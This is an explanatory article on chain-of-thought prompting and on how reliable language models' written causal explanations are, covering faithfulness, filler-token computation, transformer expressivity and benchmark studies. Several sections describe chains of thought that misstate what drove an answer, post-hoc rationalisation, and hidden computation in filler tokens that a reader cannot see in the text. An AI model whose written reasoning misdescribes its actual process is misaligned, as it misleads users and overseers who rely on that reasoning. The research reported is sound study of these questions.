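# Chain-of-thought prompting and the reliability of causal explanations written by language models

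## Causal explanations and chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before its final answer. Researchers at Google introduced the method in January 2022 to raise scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. People also ask language models causal questions, such as why a machine stopped or why sales fell, and here the steps also appeal because they read like an explanation. A reader may take them as an account of what happened in the world or of how the model arrived at its answer, but evidence that one account is correct need not be evidence that the other is.

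A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. During training on very large collections of writing, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. A prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the steps a model has already written can affect its answer in the same way the prompt can.

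### Two prompts that produce written steps

By 2022, people commonly gave a model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, each a question followed by its answer, and then the new question. The model would answer in the same form, without steps, which is called direct answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the solved examples, writing out by hand the steps that led to each answer.

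"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that gave only the answer, the model incorrectly answered 27. When the same example also showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, that 3 + 6 makes 9, and that the answer is 9.

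The main result was on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that take several steps to solve. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when it answered directly and 56.9% when the prompt included eight examples with worked steps. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that was trained further on such problems and used a second model to check its solutions. The effect depended a good deal on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. These figures are for models from 2022 and are now of historical interest.

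In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting does not require solved examples. Their method uses two prompts. The first consists of the question and the words "Let's think step by step", after which the model writes its steps. The second repeats the first prompt and the model's steps, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", after which the model supplies the answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Prompts with eight worked examples did better, at 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain on two sets of commonsense questions.

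Some of their other gains depend on how they worded the request for a direct answer. In one task the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. Direct answering scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another, while the step-by-step prompt scored about 90% with either. The step-by-step prompt did better in both comparisons, but its gain was more than twice as large in the first. The GSM8K result hardly changed under the same check.

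Since late 2024, many models have written such steps without being asked. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These are reasoning models, which their developers trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In the simplest version of that training, a chain that ends in the right answer receives a reward of 1, any other chain receives 0, and the algorithm makes the rewarded chains more probable. This reward does not depend on whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

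### What a causal explanation claims

A causal explanation states that an event happened because of a named cause, and often describes the links between them. Philosophers disagree about how much detail it should include. On Michael Strevens's account, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation of why a window shattered should include only what made a difference to whether it shattered, not what affected only how it broke. Philosophers who study mechanisms usually want more detail, including the intermediate steps through which the cause had its effect. A randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Similarly, an explanation can identify the correct cause but describe the links incorrectly.

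Suppose an online shop's website fails an hour after its engineers install a software update. They paste the server's logs into a prompt and ask a language model why the site failed, and the model's answer names the update. To judge how hard that question is, we can use the three levels of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) described in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Other writers often picture these levels as the rungs of a ladder.

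| Level | Notation | Pearl's example | The website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Are failures more common on days with an update? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If we install the update tomorrow, will the site fail? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would the site have stayed up today without the update? |

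The notation differs at each level. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x is observed. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets the factor to x, whatever value it would otherwise have taken. The last expression is the probability that y would have occurred had the factor been x, given that the factor was actually x′ and the outcome was y′. Lawyers know this as the "but for" test. As Pearl describes it, a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The engineers are asking the same kind of question when they ask why their site failed today.

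Answers at a lower level do not settle questions at a higher one. Suppose the shop holds a sale on 20 of every 100 days. Sales bring crowds, and the site fails on 30% of sale days and 2% of other days, with or without an update. The engineers add new pages for each sale, so they install updates on 80% of sale days and only 10% of other days. In the logs, the site fails on about 21% of days with an update and about 3.5% of days without one, even though the updates cause none of the failures. The sale is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither causes the other.

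When the confounder is known and recorded, Pearl's framework gives a way around it. One works out the failure rate separately for each kind of day, then weights each rate by how common that kind of day is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

For the shop this comes to 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80, or 7.6%, whether or not the engineers install an update. The formula depends on the assumption that the sale is the only thing affecting both updates and failures. Pearl points out that in this simple case, no data from the logs could confirm or refute that assumption.

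Experiments cannot answer questions at the top level either. The engineers could install updates on randomly chosen days and learn how often updates bring the site down in general, but they cannot go back to this afternoon and skip this update. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) proves more generally that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Answering those higher-level questions requires assumptions about how the system works.

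Pearl concluded in 2018 that machines that learn only from observed data are confined to association. Language models complicate this conclusion because their training text already contains people's causal claims, including reports of experiments and accident investigations. A model can therefore write a correct causal sentence without deriving it from data. How well it can explain a failure that nobody has written about yet has to be tested, since gains from chain-of-thought prompting on problems about apples and coin flips don't show this.

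### Two claims in one explanation

Suppose the model writes that the update was installed at two, the site failed at three, and the logs show no other change, so the update caused the failure. This conclusion is a claim about the website, and the engineers could test it by running the old version of the software on a copy of the site, under the same load, to see whether it fails too.

Readers may also conclude from the steps that the model based its answer on the order of events in the logs. Rerunning the old software doesn't test this. The engineer may have written in the prompt that she suspected the update, and her remark may have determined the answer. Testing this requires deleting the remark or altering the times in the logs, then checking whether the answer changes. Rerunning the software and changing the prompt are both interventions, the first on the website and the second on the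 model's input.

A model's causal explanations can be judged on accuracy, consistency, plausibility and faithfulness. Accuracy is how often the model's causal claims about the world are right. Consistency is how often the model makes the same causal claim when someone repeats the question, rewords it or reorders its parts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference for the other two terms, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a chain of thought, faithfulness is how accurately the written steps describe the factors that produced the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility and faithfulness in nearly the same way.

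Faithfulness and accuracy are easy to confuse because calling an explanation "true" could mean either. In a definition reproduced in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Oana-Maria Camburu specifies that faithfulness has nothing to do with whether the explanation gives a correct argument for the task.

An explanation can have any one of the four properties and lack the other three. Suppose the update did cause the failure, by using up the site's database connections. The model names the update, but its steps trace the failure to a new button colour, which would convince no engineer. The steps also omit the remark in the prompt that decided the answer. On a second run, the model names the hosting company instead. The first answer is accurate but has none of the other three properties.

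If the crowd at the sale brought the site down, an explanation that blames the update is wrong, but it can still be consistent, faithful or plausible without being the other two. It is only consistent if the model names the update on every run and in every wording because of a tendency from its training that its steps never mention, and the steps are muddled. It is only faithful if the steps read "the engineer suspects the update, so it was the update", which is how the model reached its answer, but they persuade nobody and the answer changes when the engineer rewords her question without the remark. The tidy timeline from two o'clock to three is only plausible if the next run names a different cause and the steps don't mention that the engineer's remark led to the answer.

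Accuracy and consistency are more closely related across many answers than within a single one. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it on nine runs out of ten, those nine answers agree. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since all ten may be identical and wrong.

Wei and colleagues found a correct answer with faulty steps in their own results. In the problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the model has to say how many remain. It worked out that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting. In a hand check of 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems, they found only one or two such cases (the paper's main text and appendix give different counts). They attributed this to the difficulty of getting the right number by luck, and warned that a model is much more likely to be right for the wrong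 reasons on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The warning applies directly to causal questions, which often take the form "did X cause Y?"

Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge whether it is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg are most concerned about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,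 together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open which computations support that answer. Later researchers disagree about how much the written steps reveal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that the steps can mislead readers about what drove an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that steps which leave out an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The dispute is partly about how strict the standard for faithfulness should be. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation approximates the process it describes and so must lose some information.

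## How writing steps first changes the answer

When a language model writes steps before its answer, it makes two random draws, one after the other. Call the question x, the steps s and the answer y. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, a set of test questions about causes, write the probability of a particular chain followed by a particular answer as p(s | x) p(y | x, s). Adding this up over every chain the model might write gives the probability of the answer:

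p(y | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

Here p(s | x) is the probability that the model writes the chain s given the question x, and p(y | x, s) is the probability that it then gives the answer y, given both the question and the chain. Because x includes any instruction to think step by step, the total probability of y, summed over all chains, can differ from its probability when the model answers directly. A user who runs the prompt once sees one chain and one answer.

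Suppose a crowd of shoppers crashed a shop's website during a sale, and a model mentions the crowd in 60% of its chains of thought. It names the crowd as the cause after 90% of those chains and 20% of the others, so it is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, of runs. A prompt that got the model to mention the crowd in 90% of its chains would raise this to 83%.

Suppose another model names the crowd in 62% of runs, whatever steps it writes. Its total under the original prompt matches the first model's, but p(y | x, s) is the same for every chain, so better steps would not improve its answers. The formula allows for both models, and telling them apart requires an experiment that edits the steps.

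Wang and colleagues point out that a model picks each step because it is probable given the question and the earlier steps, so the step may not follow from the causal structure of the problem. When they put irrelevant text before the chain of thought, accuracy fell more for models they had trained to write steps than for models they had trained to work without them.

### Why written steps add computing power

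Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. A calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent calculations fit into one pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no layers. Writing a token helps overcome this limit because the token is fed into the bottom layer on the next pass, so a result from near the top can be the starting point for further work. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes this as using the context as a form of memory.

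Tracing causes can require many dependent calculations. An engineer might have a diagram of a large system, with an arrow from each part to every part it can cause to fail, and want to know whether a path of arrows leads from the update to the crash. Computer scientists call this problem directed graph connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use it as one example in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, which analyzes how much a transformer gains from writing tokens before it answers. Their results depend on how the number of written tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

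| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Directed graph connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of fixed depth (the class TC⁰) | No |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only about log n of memory | No |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do | Not settled |
| About n² | More, including linear-time algorithms for searching a graph | Yes |
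| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Yes |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. Each "no" in the table depends on unproved conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe.

Merrill and Sabharwal show what written tokens add by proving that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Each token records one step, and the transformer looks back through the earlier tokens to find what the machine last wrote at its current position.

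The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them. It also assumes small changes to the usual design and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which one position draws on others. The tokens in the proof record the state of a machine and need not form sentences that a person could follow. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from 2026, adds that researchers have since calculated the minimum chain length that particular problems require.

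### What models can do without the steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a trained model's chain of thought is replaced with something unrelated to its content, the model can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit for the task. For some tasks, that is no better than guessing once the input is long enough. The limit holds for any training method, whether or not the chain is faithful or readable.

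One experiment gave small transformers a task that amounts to following an object through a series of rotations and naming which of 60 possible orientations it ends in. Models that learned to write the running result after each rotation were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that never wrote a chain kept track of about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

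The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with openly available parameters, named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. No Qwen3 model that He and colleagues tried scored above 3% without its chain. However, the models did equally badly on two versions of the task that a single pass can solve in principle, so the limit on depth cannot fully explain their failure. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, replacing the chain with filler cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points.

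Following a chain of if-then rules is closer to tracing causes. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small models to decide whether a target statement followed from a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". They measured depth as the number of rounds of applying the rules before the target appears, and trained on depths up to 6. With enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written derivations, even on larger puzzles and puzzles with a different structure. Written derivations were still necessary at depths beyond those in training. In eight-layer models, training on both derivations and direct answers raised the accuracy of the direct answers by about 19 percentage points at depths used in training and about 5 at greater depths.

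Vompa and Tammet also had to remove a shortcut. In the original puzzles, the more often the target appeared in the text, the more likely it was to follow from the rules (a correlation of 0.43), so a model could beat chance by counting mentions. They added near-identical puzzles with the opposite answer, which cut the correlation to 0.08. Similarly, a direct answer that names the update as the cause could be based more on how often the update appears in the logs than on any chain of events.

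Without written steps, a model can fail to combine even two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure when the second fact falls outside the patterns in the training data, even though the model knows both facts. Combining two entries from the engineers' logs may be easier, because the logs are in the prompt, while the facts in these experiments were in the model's parameters.

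Training can help models reason more deeply without written steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a graded series of training problems that does this, though its title indicates that the improvement has a limit.

Some gains from written steps may come from steering the model towards a calculation it could already do, rather than from extra depth. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) covers 25 tasks, some of them causal. The experimenters rotated the model's internal state once, just before it answered directly, and for most questions they found a direction that led it to the correct answer with no chain. This suggests that a single pass is enough for many questions. However, the experimenters needed known answers to sort helpful internal states from unhelpful ones, so the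 result doesn't show that a model could find the direction unaided.

### Gains that do not depend on what the steps mean

A chain of thought adds tokens as well as content. To separate their effects, researchers have replaced the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Although the dots are meaningless to a reader, the network still computes at each of their positions and can use the results in its answer.

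In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a four-layer model lists of short digit strings and asked whether any three added up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 strings in the list, the model scored 66% when it answered at once, which is near chance, and 100% when a run of dots came before the answer. It learned to use the dots when its training also included worked examples whose sums could all be done at the same time. Training on dots alone left it at about 71%, and adding worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help in eight of nine runs.

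Filler dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they cannot pass a result back to the first layer, because each dot is the same whatever the model has just computed. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with filler therefore stays within TC⁰, the class in the first row of the table above.

As of 2024, the commercial models that researchers had tested, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks, but later models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 five examples containing filler, with no special training. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. When the model had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

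Brauer and colleagues also recovered the intermediate numbers from the network's internal values at the dots in 82% to 94% of cases, using a second language model to pick among the candidates. When they transplanted those internal values from one system of equations to another, the answer changed about 35% of the time. So the network used the dots for computation that an observer could partly read from its internal values but not at all from the text.

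Steps with the wrong content can help too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Some models learned to first write a trace, which lists the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, considers on the way to the goal. For other models, the experimenters shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the trace of an unrelated maze.

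On new mazes of the kind used in training, models trained only on the paths solved 10.0%, those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled traces solved 83.3%. When the shuffled-trace models found a correct path, the trace they wrote with it was never valid for that maze. On one unfamiliar type of maze, these models solved 11.7%, while the correct-trace models solved none.

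These were small models writing in a code-like notation, so their results cannot show that sentences about a server log are unnecessary. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, on the same mazes. In the rotation task, by contrast, models without a meaningful chain could only guess, perhaps partly because the answer is a single orientation, which leaves no room for further steps after the chain. A maze path is a long series of tokens, and the model can work through the maze as it writes them.

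In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. They started with a model that had learned from correct traces and trained it further with this method. Its accuracy on mazes like those in its training set rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### How errors build up

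A mistake in one step becomes part of the text the model continues from. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step chain has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no mistakes. For twenty steps, the chance is about 36%. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance for ten steps is about 90%.

Measured accuracy falls as problems require more steps. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes a drastic drop even when the required skill stays the same, as when a model that can multiply two-digit numbers has to multiply a three-digit number by an eight-digit one. In the maze experiments, accuracy fell from 67.8% on mazes that needed searches of familiar length to 16.2% on those that needed the longest searches.

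Splitting a problem can help if the separate steps are much easier than the whole. The theory in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning helps when each step has many possible branches and hurts when it has few. It also predicts that the best chain length decreases as models become more capable.

The 60% figure assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. If the model misreads one timestamp in the log, several later steps may go wrong as well. When errors cluster like this, more chains have no errors, so for the same average accuracy of 95% per step, the true figure would be above 60%.

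The estimate also fails when a model corrects itself by writing that an earlier step was wrong and redoing it. Suppose it corrects half of its wrong steps. Each step then ends up right 97.5% of the time, and all ten are right about 78% of the time. But a model that rechecks its work can also replace right steps with wrong ones, and with these numbers the benefit disappears if it does this to about 1 in 38 of its right steps. Whether self-correction helps therefore depends on how well the model can tell its right steps from its wrong ones.

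A model can write a wrong step and still reach the right answer. On the longest mazes, only 51.8% of the correct paths came after a valid trace. Someone who wants only the path can ignore the invalid traces, but an engineer who wants to know how an update brought down a site needs the steps to be right. A false step may lead her to repair the wrong part even when the model has named the right cause.

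### Explanations requested after the answer

The engineers could instead ask for the cause alone, receive "the update", and then ask the model to explain. If e is the explanation, and x now stands for a question that asks for a direct answer, the order of the draws is different:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | x, y)

Steps written before the answer can influence it, though they do not necessarily do so. An explanation written afterward cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer was already written.

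The answer can influence the explanation, though. If the model had happened to name the hosting company, and the engineers had asked it to explain why, it would probably have used the same logs to argue that the hosting company was at fault. The explanation may still be accurate about the website, and even faithful, but it can only describe a choice the model has already made. If the engineers then ask the model to reconsider, the explanation is part of the new prompt and can affect the next answer.

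Reasoning models often add a short explanation for the user after the answer. The chain of thought before the answer could have affected it, but this explanation could not, and the two may give different reasons.

Steps written before the answer can still have almost no effect on it. If the engineer's remark about the update determines the answer before the model writes anything, p(y | x, s) is nearly the same for every chain. Even a careful timeline of the failure is then a post-hoc rationalisation, because it justifies an answer that was already settled, even though it appears before that answer in the text.

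## Which analytic tasks gain from step-by-step prompting

By 2024, many researchers expected chain-of-thought prompting to help with almost any question that called for reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by searching all 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year. They found 110 papers that compared step-by-step answers with direct answers from the same model on the same questions, with 1,218 such comparisons on 264 datasets.

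Written steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this difference in favour of chain-of-thought prompting, because the steps also use more computation. They argue that a fair comparison would allow direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

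They also ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These models are now old, but few later studies cover as many kinds of question. The table gives the average accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Kind of question | Direct answering | Written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
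| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Soft reasoning means questions in everyday language that take more than a simple inference. Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

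Across the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense datasets, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Most of the clear gains came from two datasets whose designers wrote the questions to need several steps. Sprague and colleagues also tried four common wordings of the step-by-step instruction on one model and got similar average results.

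### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. They divide the work into planning, which turns the question into a formal description, and execution, which derives the answer from that description. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning gives the equation 1.2n = 48, and execution divides 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

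The experimenters tested which stage benefits from written steps. Each model wrote its plan as a Python program or, for logic problems, as a set of formulas. It then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. In another version, separate software ran the program or solved the formulas.

For many models and datasets, most of the gain over direct answering appeared only when the model wrote out the execution of a plan. Separate solver software did better still in most settings, which led Sprague and colleagues to call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. This fits the account in the previous section, where written steps let a model carry out calculations that depend on one another. A question such as where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup involves no long calculation, so there is less for the steps to improve.

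### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which step-by-step prompting makes models perform worse. There were too many possible tasks to search at random, so they drew on psychology experiments that had identified tasks people do worse when they think in words. They chose six of these tasks. On three, they expected step-by-step reasoning to hurt models too, because people's difficulty seemed to come from the limits of language or from a tendency to favour general rules.

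Step-by-step prompting lowered some models' accuracy on a task that uses an artificial grammar, a set of rules that generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings and has to decide whether a new one follows the same rules, so guessing would score 50%. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they did worse when told to look for them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

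OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. The 36.3-point gap is the largest on the grammar task, but it is between two different models, because the experimenters could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

The face recognition task gave each model a face and asked it to find the same person among five candidates who all fit the same verbal description. All six models scored lower when they wrote out their steps, although one of the drops was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

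In the last of the three tasks, the model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature predicted the class correctly 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model guessed each vehicle's class, was shown the right label, and repeated the list until it got every vehicle right or had made 15 passes. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 and 6.4, respectively.

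With written steps, GPT-4o stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, even after the correct label for every vehicle had appeared in the prompt. It would get the same score by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. The loss disappeared when the experimenters explicitly told the model to match licence plates, so the written steps had led it to a poor strategy rather than made the task impossible.

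On the other three tasks, the human result did not consistently carry over to models. When models judged whether two statements contradicted each other, written steps raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. Steps made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. They mostly helped when models chose the best of four apartments based on a long list of features, a task that overloads people's memory but keeps every feature in the model's context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest version, but Llama 3.1 70B, which often failed to give any answer after writing its steps, fell from 44% to 5% on a harder one.

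Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they had reason to suspect that step-by-step prompting would hurt performance, so their results cannot show how often it does so on ordinary questions. To check that their method of choosing tasks worked better than random selection, they drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected. No sample showed a larger average loss than their own results.

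### Whether the instruction still helps

Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote steps by default for reasoning problems, so a user who adds "think step by step" to a prompt may be asking for something the model would do anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton measured what the phrase still added. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each condition.

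Instructions to reason step by step generally raised the average accuracy of the five non-reasoning models tested, compared with instructions to answer directly. The gains were largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%). The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant.

Meincke and colleagues also counted only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 runs. On this measure, step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1% and did not significantly change GPT-4o's, but it lowered the scores of the other three models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's falling by 17.2%. Step-by-step prompting helped with difficult questions but occasionally caused errors on questions that the models would otherwise have answered correctly.

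Step-by-step prompting can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it always answers correctly. Suppose a model that answers directly gets an easy question right in 25 of 25 runs and a hard one right in 5 of 25. With written steps, it gets the easy question right in 23 runs and the hard one in 15. Its average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the number of questions it answers correctly in every run falls from one to none. Requiring a correct answer in every run is a strict test, since a model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only about a 78% chance of being right in all 25 runs.

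In a third condition, the prompt contained only the question, and most responses still included some short reasoning. Meincke and colleagues conclude that asking for an answer without explanation can itself lower accuracy. Adding a step-by-step instruction to a question asked on its own should therefore help less than the comparison with direct answering suggests.

Step-by-step prompting did very little for reasoning models. Average accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly every time fell by 13.1%.

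Training had already taught these models to reason before answering, and they may still do so when asked for a direct answer, so these small changes don't show that written reasoning no longer helps. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes cases in which such models reasoned despite an instruction to answer directly, or discarded a correct answer they had been given and started again. The Wharton result for reasoning models therefore reflects the effect of adding the extra sentence to the prompt. Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself requires comparing the same model with and without it.

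More specific instructions can still change a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) told a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant body of knowledge and notice when information was missing. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. A second prompt, which told the model to express doubt at every step, lowered the score from 84.8% to 80.2%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the first prompt raised the score from 58.4% to 62.0%, and the second lowered it from 58.4% to 46.3%. Neither prompt significantly changed the score on GPQA. Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because each prompt altered several features of the reasoning at once.

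### Whether written reasoning helps at all

Step-by-step prompting clearly helps with hard mathematics, since Qwen3-32B's performance on AIME problems collapsed without its chain of thought. Results on other kinds of questions are more mixed.

The main study by Nyandwi and colleagues, from August 2026, covers 15 openly available models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. About half are reasoning models, and most of these have a counterpart from the same family trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. The table gives each group's average accuracy on six benchmarks, the first three of which include images.

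| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Visual reasoning | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| MMMU | Knowledge with images | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 fields | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reading questions | 54.1% | 58.4% |

Both groups usually wrote out their reasoning steps. The experimenters used chain-of-thought prompts wherever a benchmark supplied them, and about 94% of the responses to the text-only benchmarks contained visible reasoning. The table therefore compares trained reasoning with mostly prompted reasoning, and the 7-point difference on MATH-500 understates how much a model's score would drop if it answered without writing any steps.

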